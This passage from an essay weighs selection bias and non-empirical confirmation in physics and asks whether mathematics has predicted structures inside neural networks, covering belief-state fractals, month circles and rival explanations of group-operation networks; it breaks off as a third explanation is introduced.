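At either rate, there will almost certainly be a success for people to talk about. Someone who thinks the two rates equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 50.1% after hearing about a success that the speaker chose because it was a success. If the speaker had instead drawn one posit at random and it had succeeded, the listener should raise the probability to 91%, because a randomly drawn posit is ten times as likely to succeed at the higher rate.

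This is a serious problem for using the positron to support mathematical claims about neural networks. The people who make the comparison know how Dirac's story ended, and they could have chosen Vulcan instead. A fairer sample would include cases regardless of their outcome, for example everything proposed in a given set of papers. The 1931 paper is a very small sample of this kind, since including everything it proposed means counting the monopole as well as the anti-electron, whether or not the monopole helps the argument. But even this sample isn't quite fair, because the anti-electron is one reason the paper is famous.

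Choosing this example because it is a famous success doesn't weaken the evidence that positrons exist, and we can still ask why the prediction succeeded. For example, Dirac's equation had already accounted for the electron's spin and the spectrum of hydrogen. That seems a better reason for confidence than a physicist having once made a successful prediction. But we can't tell from a single case which of its features mattered. Le Verrier used the same extremely well-tested theory, Newtonian gravity, to predict both Neptune, which astronomers found, and Vulcan, which doesn't exist.

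### When nobody can find an alternative

Physicists were confident in the Higgs mechanism for decades before they found the particle, partly because nobody had come up with anything else that did the same job. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, use probability theory to examine whether this is a good reason. They use four variables:

- $T$: the theory is empirically adequate, for future observations as well as past ones.
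- $F_A$: scientists have looked hard for an alternative and not found one.
- $Y$: the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. An alternative has to meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments.
- $D$: how difficult it is to find alternatives, given the scientists' abilities and resources.

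A theory about particles doesn't predict whether physicists will find alternatives to it, so their failure to find one ($F_A$) can't directly support the claim that the theory is adequate ($T$). It supports $T$ indirectly, through the number of alternatives that exist ($Y$). If there are few, scientists are less likely to find one, and the theory they already have is more likely to be adequate. Failing to find an alternative therefore suggests that there are few, which raises the probability of $T$.

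Dawid and colleagues prove that $P(T \mid F_A)$ is greater than $P(T)$ under five assumptions. First, for someone who already knows the number of alternatives, $Y$, learning $F_A$ doesn't change the probability of $T$. Second, the difficulty of the problem, $D$, is independent of $Y$. Third, failure to find an alternative doesn't become more likely as the number of alternatives grows, or less likely as the problem gets harder. Fourth, the theory doesn't become more likely to be adequate as the number of alternatives grows. Fifth, there are at least two possible numbers of alternatives for which both failure and adequacy are strictly less likely under the larger number. The result holds even for people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

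The theorem leaves open how large the increase is. Suppose there are either few alternatives or many, with equal probability, and that the theory has an 80% chance of being adequate if there are few and a 20% chance if there are many. Its initial probability is then 50%. If the problem is fairly easy, scientists fail to find an alternative 80% of the time when there are few and 20% of the time when there are many. Their failure raises the probability of few alternatives to 80%, and that of the theory to

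$$0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 0.68$$

If there is a 50% chance that the problem is too hard for anyone to find an alternative even if one exists, the same failure to find one raises the probability of the theory only to 56%, while the probability that the problem is that hard rises to 67%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that scientists' failure to find an alternative may be better evidence that the problem is beyond them than that their theory is right. Dirac's mistake about the proton is a possible example, since the proton was the only known positive particle that might have been a hole.

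Dawid and colleagues suggest using a field's past success to estimate how many alternatives a new theory has. If similar theories in the same research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, because otherwise scientists would often have settled on a wrong one. The estimates for those earlier theories can then serve as a starting point for the new one. They call this the *meta-inductive argument* and admit that their version is informal and gives only a partial justification.

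The most promising way to turn a success like Dirac's into trust in another theory is to argue from the record of similar theories, but that takes more than one success. Dawid and colleagues assume that experiments have confirmed "a substantial share" of the similar theories, and a single selected case doesn't show how large that share is. The theories must also belong to the same research programme, so particle physicists' successes are no evidence about how many mathematical descriptions would fit a neural network. Even within one programme, the argument can count evidence twice, because an older theory's correct predictions may already be ordinary evidence for a new theory that extends it.

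Philippe van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects to the assumption that a theory is more likely to be adequate if it has fewer rivals. He says scientists don't pick theories at random, so the number of rivals shouldn't matter. One could defend the assumption by appealing to scientists' ability to pick the right theory, or to a rule that gives unknown theories equal probabilities. He thinks the first defence already relies on non-empirical evidence and the second is doubtful. The proof would then convince only people who already accepted non-empirical evidence.

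Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. Ten theories each have a probability of 10%, and a background assumption is true if any of the first five is true. When scientists rule out the first theory, the background assumption becomes less likely. He argues that this should lower the probabilities of the second to fifth theories, although they now have fewer rivals. This seems to count the same evidence twice. Ruling out the first theory raises each of the other nine to 1/9. The background assumption's fall from 1/2 to 4/9 already follows from that update, so it gives no further reason to lower any theory's probability. The example would work if the data that eliminated the first theory also counted against similar theories, but then the data would lower their probabilities, not the change in the number of rivals.

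His main objection is stronger. A strict empiricist may deny that facts about how scientists arrive at theories are evidence about the world, and the theorem, which assumes such a fact, gives them no reason to change their mind. The assumption itself seems reasonable, because scientists can settle on the wrong theory only if there is more than one to find.

Carlo Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, worries more about the effect on science. He accepts that scientists have always used non-empirical arguments, but thinks that relying on them too much makes science less reliable. His example is string theory, a proposed theory of all the forces. Many physicists have had great confidence in it, although no experiment has confirmed it. Dawid's *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020) replies to several criticisms and maintains that non-empirical arguments are selective enough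 to be informative. Dawid also argues that they give scientists a reason to pursue rival research programmes rather than suppress them. That seems right for the no-alternatives argument at least, since failing to find a rival theory is weak evidence unless people have seriously looked for one.

### Worth testing, or worth believing?

Much of this disagreement matters less for pursuit, the decision to work on a theory without necessarily believing it. That decision depends on what a test would cost and what a discovery would be worth, as well as on how probable the theory is. Suppose a search costs one unit, a discovery would be worth 1,000, and the search has a 50% chance of finding a monopole of a certain kind if there are any. Even if the chance that they exist is only 1%, the expected gain is

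$$0.01\times0.5\times1000 = 5$$

so the search is worth its cost, although it would be foolish to believe in the monopole on those odds.

Monopole searches often take few extra resources because they use equipment built for other purposes. NOvA was built to study neutrinos, LHAASO is a general cosmic-ray observatory, and another search used a beam pipe that the CMS team no longer needed. In a 1981 letter that Mukhi (2005) quotes in *Dirac's conception of the magnetic monopole, and its modern avatars*, Dirac himself wrote, "I am inclined now to believe that monopoles do not exist." Physicists who agreed with him could still have good reason to search.

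Claims about neural networks are usually even easier to test, so they are worth testing without much support from the history of physics. Once researchers have tested a claim, the history matters much less. Even if we ignore selection, the success of the positron prediction raised the estimate above from 1/2 to 2/3, which doubles the odds. Passing a test that true claims pass nine times as often as false ones would multiply the odds by nine.

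## Has mathematics predicted a structure inside a neural network before anyone looked?

Mathematics has predicted a structure inside a very small neural network at least once. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) calculated that a network trained on a certain random stream of letters should contain a fractal, a shape whose pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and then found the fractal in the network's activations. This was a *theory-first claim*, meaning one derived from theory before anyone had looked.

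Other researchers started from shapes that people had already seen in language models, such as a circle formed by the months of the year. They derived these shapes from the statistics of ordinary text and then predicted some further details. We learn more about the language models people use from this work than from the first line of research, which made bolder predictions but mostly about toy networks. However, much of this work explains earlier findings.

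### Keeping track of a hidden state

Shai and colleagues generated their training data with *hidden Markov models*. Such a model is always in one of a few states. At each step it emits a token and moves to another state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities. Someone who sees only the tokens has to estimate the state in order to predict as well as possible. Their best estimate is a list of probabilities, one for each state, which the theory calls a *belief state*. (The term doesn't imply that a network has beliefs in the ordinary sense.)

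Write the current belief as a row of probabilities, $\eta$. For each token $x$ there is a table $T^{(x)}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the model, if it is in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. After token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator just adds up the entries of the numerator, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

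In the Zero-One-Random process, a 0 comes first, then a 1, then a random digit, and then the cycle starts again. It has three states, $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, according to which of these comes next. The table for the token 1 is

$$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\ \tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row means that from $S_1$ the process always emits a 1 and moves to $S_R$. The third means that from $S_R$ it emits a 1 half the time, and then moves to $S_0$.

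Someone who starts watching at a random moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token they see is a 1. Then

$$\eta\,T^{(1)} = \left(\tfrac16,\;0,\;\tfrac13\right),\qquad \eta' = \left(\tfrac13,\;0,\;\tfrac23\right)$$

They should now think a random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and a 0 with probability 1/3. If they then see another 1, it must have been the random digit, so they know the state. If they see a 0 instead, their belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0) and they still can't be sure.

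With this last belief, the next token is a 1 with probability 1/2. The probability is the same for someone who knows nothing about the state, and for someone who is certain that the next digit is random. However, the three beliefs give different probabilities for the token after that. Developers train a language model only to predict the next token, but a network that discarded the differences between these beliefs would predict worse one step later. The theory therefore implies that the network should keep the whole belief.

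### How three states produce a fractal

Three probabilities that sum to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The Zero-One-Random process produces only a few such points. Shai and colleagues wanted a shape that would be hard to find by accident, so they used Mess3, a process with three states and three tokens (A, B and C) that Sarah Marzen and James Crutchfield had introduced in 2017. In their version, the process stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each state emits its own token 85% of the time.

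Suppose an observer sees an A, the first state's token. If they were certain of the first state, the update formula leaves them 99% sure of it. If they were certain of the second, it moves them to 37% for the first state, 59% for the second and 3% for the third. If they were certain of the third, the last two figures swap. An A therefore moves the corners of the triangle to three points inside it, and moves every other belief into the smaller triangle they form, where the first state always has a probability of at least 37%.

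B and C do the same for the other two states. After any token, one of the three probabilities is at least 37%, which leaves a hole in the middle of the large triangle. The next token shrinks this whole picture, including the hole, into each of the smaller triangles. Every further token repeats this, so the holes have ever smaller holes around them. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020) shows that belief updating is an *iterated function system*, the kind of repeated shrinking mathematicians use to construct fractals. Their *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) plots the beliefs for several other simple three-state processes, and many of the plots are fractals.

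### Looking in 64 dimensions

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. It received sequences of As, Bs and Cs and no information about the states. After training, they recorded its activations on every possible input and calculated the correct belief for each. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional view of the 64-dimensional activations that best matched the beliefs. In this view, the activations formed a slightly blurred copy of the predicted fractal.

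The regression could have created the fractal itself, because the researchers supplied a target position for each point, so they ran several controls. When they assigned the fractal's points to the wrong inputs, the regression placed every activation near the centre of the triangle. This shows that 64 dimensions did not give it enough freedom to produce the shape from arbitrary data. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. The detailed fractal was also absent early in training and emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved.

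These controls leave open a more modest explanation, that the fractal may appear because the network represents next-token probabilities. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is an A equals about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the probability of the first state, and B and C depend on the second and third states in the same way. The next-token probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal, and any network that predicts well must contain them in some form.

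A second process separates the two possibilities because many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token. It emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these belief states. Distances between the belief states fitted the measurements with an R² of 0.95 (the share of variation that a fit accounts for), while distances between next-token probabilities gave an R² of 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token, as the theory implied.

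However, they found this geometry only when they joined the activations of all the layers. It was not in any single layer, including the last, where they had found the fractal. They explain that a network can drop a distinction by the last layer if the next token doesn't depend on it. This is reasonable, but an earlier post, also called *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, presents it as a guess about something they had already observed. The theory did not predict which layer would contain the geometry, so failing to find it in one layer would not have refuted the theory.

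The theory also didn't require the beliefs to be laid out linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer, with weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that solves the second task perfectly without a linear layout. Regression could therefore have failed even on a network that predicted perfectly. As with the anti-electron, the mathematics gave a precise result only when combined with another premise, here that training produces linear representations.

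Dirac published his prediction before Anderson took his photograph, whereas the prediction and test of the fractal came out together in April 2024, so outsiders have to trust the researchers about which came first. But the researchers couldn't have adjusted the fractal to suit the network, because its shape follows entirely from the Mess3 tables. They also acknowledge that they showed only that the network represents the beliefs, and did not test whether it computes them by anything like Bayes' rule.

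### An unexpected second fractal

A transformer layer has two main parts. *Attention* adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of vectors from that position and earlier ones. The *MLP* then transforms each token's vector separately. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues trained single-layer transformers on Mess3 and looked at the activations between the two parts. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most and needs no information about the beliefs. They saw the expected fractal after the MLP, but also a different one before it that the 2024 theory had not predicted.

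Bayes' rule works one token at a time, with each new belief depending on the last. Attention handles all the tokens at once and can only add up a separate contribution from each. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what belief updating would look like under this restriction:

$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\pi\,T^{|z_s}\,T^{\,d-s} - \pi\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, and $\pi\,T^{|z_s}$ is the belief of someone who has seen only the token at position $s$. Multiplying by $T^{\,d-s}$ carries that belief forward to the current position, $d$. The formula gives a fractal that closely resembles the unexpected one.

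It also implies how quickly attention should fade with distance. In Mess3, let $x$ be the probability of moving from one state to a particular other state. Each step back should multiply a token's influence by $1-3x$. For $x = 0.15$, the influence should fall to 55%, then 30%, then 17%. The trained network's attention weights fell at this rate. But Piotrowski and colleagues say they had already noticed this when they connected attention to the formula, so the pattern helped them find the theory and can't also count as a successful prediction.

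They did better with larger values of $x$. If $x$ is more than 1/3, $1-3x$ is negative, and a token's influence should alternate between positive and negative. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head (one unit of attention) can't produce this pattern. Two heads can, if one contributes the positive terms and the other the negative ones. In the experiments, networks with one head learned an incomplete version of the geometry and predicted worse, while those with two heads learned the pattern the formula gave. The prediction could easily have failed, since the network might have learned some other way to predict well with one head.

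The formula is most accurate when each state emits its own token between 20% and 60% of the time, and the errors gradually grow outside this range. There is also no derivation of how the MLP turns one fractal into the other.

Simplex, the research organisation that Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded, has since extended the original theory, which placed all beliefs in a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions, a *simplex*. Some processes would need infinitely many hidden states to be described this way, but only a few in a more general mathematics that includes quantum theory. Simplex reports that networks trained on such processes represent the smaller description, whose points need not lie in a simplex. The extension makes the theory harder to refute in general, but the theory still implies a definite shape for each process.

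### Ten dimensions or 242

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested a case where two rival theories predicted very different numbers. The researchers ran five independent processes, where beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions, and merged the five outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the training data showed that each token had five parts.

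A network could track one joint belief about all five processes. Each process has three states, so there are $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and this belief varies in 242 dimensions. Or the network could track five separate beliefs, each in its own set of directions, which needs only $5\times2 = 10$ dimensions. Because the processes are independent, both methods predict equally well. To account for 95% of the variation in the activations, the joint representation should need 135 dimensions and the separate one 10. The trained network needed 11. A larger network, with a residual stream of 480 numbers, more than enough for the joint belief, gave a similar result.

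The researchers also replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which made separate tracking less accurate than joint tracking. The networks still shrank to about ten dimensions early in training and spread into more only later, so the result doesn't depend on separate tracking being the best solution. But these were small networks trained on artificial data, and the researchers' suggestion that large language models also separate the world into parts is an extrapolation.

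In a 2026 post on Simplex's blog, Ray, Riechers and Shai describe a similar test with two versions of Mess3, where each sequence comes entirely from one version. The network should track the beliefs for both versions, and shrink each triangle as that version becomes less likely to be the source. Each triangle becomes a cone when plotted against the probability that its version is the source. A linear fit recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.985 on new sequences. The R² was about 0.45 for an untrained network, so even a network that has learned nothing can give a fairly good fit. The cones were clearest when the researchers started training from small weights.

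### Attempts with ordinary language

We don't know the hidden states behind ordinary text, so we can't calculate what a reader should believe about them. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden state that he controlled. He had a language model, Gemma-2-2B, write 400,000 short documents while he nudged its activations along one of eight directions. He treated the directions as a ring, and the active one occasionally changed to one of its two neighbours. Because he knew the rule for these changes, he could calculate what an ideal reader would believe about the active direction at each token. He then trained a new network, with 110 million parameters, on the documents alone.

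A linear fit recovered the ideal reader's beliefs from this network with an R² of 0.49. That is much lower than in the toy studies, but the network identified the active direction 58% of the time, and even the ideal reader was right only 76% of the time. A control network was trained on the same eight directions, but with jumps to any of the other seven instead of to neighbours. Its R² on the ring documents was 0.41, so most of the first network's score came from recognising eight kinds of text, and only a little from learning the ring. The two networks did equally well on the part of each document before the first change of direction, where having learned the ring can't help.

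Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight states and found that the averages formed a ring in the right order. He realised that this might be an artefact, because activations just after a change still carry traces of the previous state. That state is always a neighbour, so each average moves towards those of its neighbours. When he used only the text before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. But when he searched for the best-fitting circle in any plane, the true order still fitted better than all 2,519 other possible orders. This did not happen in the control networks.

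Even this ring may have a simpler explanation. A network that has learned the rule should always assign some probability to the state having just moved to a neighbour, so its average estimate for each state will include some probability for the two neighbours. Those averages would form a ring even if the network did not arrange the eight states themselves in a circle.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief triangles in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. He used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary of 16,384. He sorted these directions into groups and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. Thirteen groups passed his screening, as did three of the groups he assembled at random for comparison.

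A triangle can appear even if the model doesn't represent how likely each of three possibilities is. Several directions might each respond to a different kind of text and together cover a triangle, which Levinson calls a *tiling artifact*. In that case, the best single direction should predict the next token as well as the position in the triangle does. The position did better for five of the thirteen real groups on at least one of two sets of samples, and for two of them on both. According to the results, no random group passed this test, but the caption of the results table mentions one that did. The very small p-values also need some caution, because the calculation counts scores for 50 tokens from the same samples as separate pieces of evidence.

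Levinson then pushed the model towards different corners and checked whether its text changed as expected. Random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, similar to most of the real groups. The best real group scored 0.42, and its corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person. But this group's advantage in predicting tokens disappeared in the middle of the triangle, where a real mixture of possibilities should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, which seems right. For a model like Gemma, the theory implies only that such shapes exist, not which ones or where. In this respect it is more like Dirac's prediction of the monopole, which did not specify its mass, than his prediction of the anti-electron.

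### Why the months form a circle

By 2024, researchers had found that language models represent months and days of the week as points around a circle. Historical years lie along a rippled curve, and a linear probe can recover a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives all of these shapes from one assumption about text.

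They began with *word embeddings*, simple models that have a single vector for each word and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate probabilities. Earlier work had shown that multiplying the matching entries of two words' vectors and adding them up gives approximately

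$$M_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

which is positive if the words appear together more often than chance would suggest.

Suppose there were only four words, the names of the seasons, and $M$ was 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The dot products of the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) match these values exactly, and the vectors are four evenly spaced points on a circle.

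For the twelve months, Karkada and colleagues assume that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the interval between the months. January and March should be as strongly associated as June and August. Call the association $C(d)$ for months $d$ apart, where $C(d) = C(-d)$. The main directions in which the embeddings vary come from the eigenvectors of $M$, which here are lists of twelve numbers that $M$ only rescales. A wave with one cycle per year is such a list:

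$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12} = \left[\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi d}{12}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12}$$

The sine terms that should appear on the right cancel, because $C(d)$ and $C(-d)$ are equal. The number in square brackets, $\lambda$, does not depend on the month. A sine wave gives the same $\lambda$, so apart from a constant factor, month $i$ has the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\lambda}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\;\sin\frac{2\pi i}{12}\right)$$

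which lie on a circle in calendar order. Waves with two or more cycles per year are also eigenvectors. But the association falls off smoothly as the interval grows, which gives the faster waves a smaller $\lambda$, and so the circle dominates.

The assumption is about text, not networks, so anyone can check it by counting words. Karkada and colleagues found that it held well for words for months and years in Wikipedia. The check could have failed, for example if some months had appeared together unusually often. The circles they derived closely matched those in a large language model, although they had proved the result only for word embeddings.

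### What was new in the symmetry theory

The theory also implied patterns that nobody had reported. Years do not repeat in a cycle as months do, but the theory still gives waves, with frequencies that depend on how quickly the association between years weakens as they get further apart. Plotted along any two of the main directions, the years should therefore trace a *Lissajous curve*, the looping figure that a point draws when it swings from side to side at one rate and up and down at another.

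The theory also predicted how accurately a linear probe could read a year or a place from the vectors. If the probe uses only the $r$ strongest directions, its squared error should fall roughly as $1/r$ for dates. For places, which have two coordinates, it should fall only as $1/\sqrt{r}$, so halving the error takes four times as many directions. Karkada and colleagues confirmed the Lissajous curves and the decay of the error for dates in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The new predictions were therefore confirmed in the simple models that the theory describes, while the results from the language model were mainly further examples of known shapes.

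The researchers were surprised to find that when they deleted all the information about which months appear together, they still got a circle of months in the right order. The derivation above uses that information, so its explanation was incomplete. They concluded that the circle must also come from other words, since "ski" appears more often with December and "beach" with August. In a model of many seasonal words, each word strengthens the yearly wave, while deleting the pairs of months changes only 144 entries of a huge table. In a separate test, they showed that a handful of very seasonal words was enough to bring back the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

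The theory doesn't cover how language models use context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb. When a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the arrangement of the months' representations becomes more circular from one layer to the next, and Karkada and colleagues cannot yet explain how.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the argument to other symmetries. A mathematical *group* is a set of transformations that you can combine and undo, such as moving every month forward by the same number of places. If a group's transformations leave the associations between words unchanged, the embeddings must consist of certain standard patterns for that group, which for months are the sine and cosine waves.

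Their musical example has 24 major and minor chords. All the chords can be shifted up or down in pitch, or turned upside down, which exchanges major and minor. Storan and colleagues counted which chords occur close together in 371 chorales by Bach, and found that associations unchanged by these operations accounted for 82% of the variation. The theory then implies that the major chords lie on one circle and the minor chords on another of the same size, in the same plane. The chords' vectors pointed almost exactly in the directions the theory implies (an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match). Musicians have long known the order of chords around these circles as the circle of fifths, and other researchers had already found it in chord embeddings, so the theory again mostly explained a known structure.

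Earlier in 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that large language models represent stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues assumed that the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky. If so, the sphere should be the first and strongest set of patterns in a series called *spherical harmonics*. The first set takes up three dimensions, the next five and the next seven. They checked the earlier study's activations and found these sets, in the predicted order, in five of the seven language models.

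This comes closer than the other results to predicting a new structure inside large language models. The activations already existed, but the earlier study had reported only a sphere. The theory could also have failed, and the predicted pattern did not appear in two of the seven models. Storan and colleagues got a rougher version of the same layout from word counts in four old astronomy books, which supports the idea that the pattern comes from text rather than from the method used to find it.

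### Prediction and later explanation

| Finding | Main premise | Known before the theory? | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 fractal | Training produces a linear copy of the ideal beliefs | No | Toy transformer |
| Second fractal | Attention adds separate contributions | Yes | Toy transformer |
| Need for a second attention head | The same | Apparently not | Toy transformer |
| About 10 dimensions, not 242 | Networks track independent parts separately | No | Toy transformers |
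| Circle of months | Association depends only on the interval | Yes | Word embeddings and a language model |
| Lissajous curves, decay of decoding error | The same | No | Word embeddings |
| Patterns beyond the sphere of stars | Association depends only on the angle in the sky | The sphere was, the rest apparently not | Seven language models |

An explanation that comes after the observation can still be good evidence for a theory. Einstein's account of Mercury's orbit, for example, counted strongly for his theory because he could not adjust the answer. The explanation for the circle of months is respectable by this standard, since anyone can check its assumption without looking inside a network.

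*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Karkada and thirteen others, argues that a general theory of how networks learn is beginning to emerge, and proposes calling it *learning mechanics*. It points to simple networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, simplifying limits such as infinite width, and empirical laws for how performance improves with scale. It also cites behaviour that recurs across very different networks and progress in understanding training settings.

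This case is stronger than an appeal to the positron because it rests on many results rather than one famous success. It still has some of the same selection problem, because people arguing for a theory naturally collect the results that worked. The proposed theory would also mainly describe averages and other coarse quantities, much as the theory of gases gives the pressure without following each molecule. According to the paper, the theory will probably fail for many small or specially built networks, and the detailed mechanisms of particular models are a matter for interpretability. A theory of this kind could correctly predict that the months form a circle in most language models without explaining what any one model does with the circle.

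## What happens when two mathematical accounts fit the same network?

In 2023 and 2024, two teams studied the same kind of small network, found very regular patterns in its weights, and used different mathematics to explain what it was computing. Each team said it had completely reverse-engineered the network's method. A third team then showed that both had found part of a larger structure, and compared the explanations by how much the team could prove with each.

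The networks had learned to combine two elements of a finite group, just as two shifts around the months of the year combine into one.

### Multiplying matrices

There are six ways to rearrange three objects, counting the *identity*, which leaves everything in place. Doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the six, and each has an inverse that undoes it. The product $ab$ means doing $b$ first and then $a$. A network learning this group receives $a$ and $b$ and must pick $ab$ from the six possible answers.

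A *representation* gives each element of a group a matrix, in such a way that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. To get one for this group, put the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Two of the rearrangements then rotate the triangle, and the three that swap a pair of objects reflect it. The matrices for the identity, one rotation and one reflection are

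$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The *character* of an element, written $\chi$, is the sum of the numbers on its matrix's diagonal from top left to bottom right. It is 2 for the identity, −1 for both rotations and 0 for all three reflections.

According to Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, the network turns $a$ and $b$ into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\chi(abc^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the inverse of $c$. Suppose $a$ swaps the first two objects and $b$ swaps the last two, so that $ab$ is a rotation. The scores are:

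| Candidate $c$ | What $abc^{-1}$ is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer, $ab$ | The identity | 2 |
| Any of the three swaps | A reflection | 0 |
| The identity or the other rotation | A rotation | −1 |

The correct answer, $c = ab$, scores highest because $abc^{-1}$ is then the identity, where the character is largest. This is true in every finite group, so the same method works for all of them, provided that the representation gives each element a different matrix.

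Nanda and other colleagues had already studied a network that added numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 of them. They found that it used sines and cosines. This is a special case of the matrix method, with a rotation for each number. If the number 1 rotates the clock by $k$ hours, the character gives the score

$$2\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}$$

which is largest when $c$ is the right sum. The network used several values of $k$ at once. The scores for all of them peak at the right answer, so they reinforce one another there.

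Chughtai and colleagues tested their account mainly on $S_5$, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Mathematicians can break any representation into a short list of basic ones, called *irreducible representations*. The network seemed to use two of these. One assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The other, called the "standard" representation, uses four-by-four matrices. Their characters together accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. When the researchers kept only this part of the scores, the network's loss (its measure of error) fell by 70%.

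The researchers also found that the network's input and output weight tables, which could have varied in up to 120 independent ways, varied in only 17, one for each entry of the two matrices. They reported that they could read the matrix for $ab$ from the activations, and that removing the parts their account relied on destroyed the network's performance.

### Following the objects

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on $S_5$ and on the 720 rearrangements of six objects. They noticed that the neurons took only a few distinct values, and proposed that the networks use a method that doesn't multiply large matrices.

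A *subgroup* is a part of a group that is itself a group. With three objects, the identity and the swap of the first two form a subgroup, because neither moves the third. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same element of the group gives a *coset*. The cosets of this subgroup divide the six rearrangements into three pairs, and both rearrangements in a pair send the object in place 3 to the same place.

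Each neuron in these networks adds one number from $a$ to one from $b$ and replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose a neuron checks whether $ab$ moves the object in place 3 to place 1. First, $b$ moves that object to some intermediate place. Then $a$ moves whatever is in some particular place to place 1. The object ends up in place 1 only if these two places are the same. For places 1, 2 and 3, the neuron can get −2, 0 or 2 from $b$ and 2, 0 or −2 from $a$, so the numbers add to zero exactly when the places match.

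If the total is positive, $ab$ does not move the object from place 3 to place 1, and the network can lower the score of every candidate that does. A second neuron with all the signs reversed responds to negative totals. With enough neurons of this kind, the network can rule out every answer but one.

To test this account, Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's input varied within cosets, compared with its overall variation. In 228 networks, this ratio was below 1 for over 99% of the neurons, and below one in a million for most of those. They chose the best-fitting subgroup for each neuron, out of 156 for $S_5$, which makes the fit look better than it should, but this is very unlikely to produce ratios that small by chance.

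Stander and colleagues also altered the networks. Reversing the signs of the numbers from one input reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both sets left it at 100%, as expected if all that matters is that the two sets cancel. They then changed the neurons to output the absolute value of a negative total instead of zero. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$ without retraining. This makes sense if a neuron only has to distinguish zero from everything else, and Stander and colleagues say the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

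They couldn't find any sign that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except for the representation that consists of 1s and −1s. They instead attributed the match between scores and characters to the network counting how many cosets $ab$ and $c$ share. With three objects, this means counting those that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place. In the three rows of the table above, the counts are 3, 1 and 0, each one more than the character. The same is true of the standard representation of $S_5$. So nobody could use the scores alone to decide between the two methods, however closely the scores fitted the characters.

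Stander and colleagues concluded that, even with a task this simple, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

### Three arrows and six matrices

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in the weights and worked out how they fit together.

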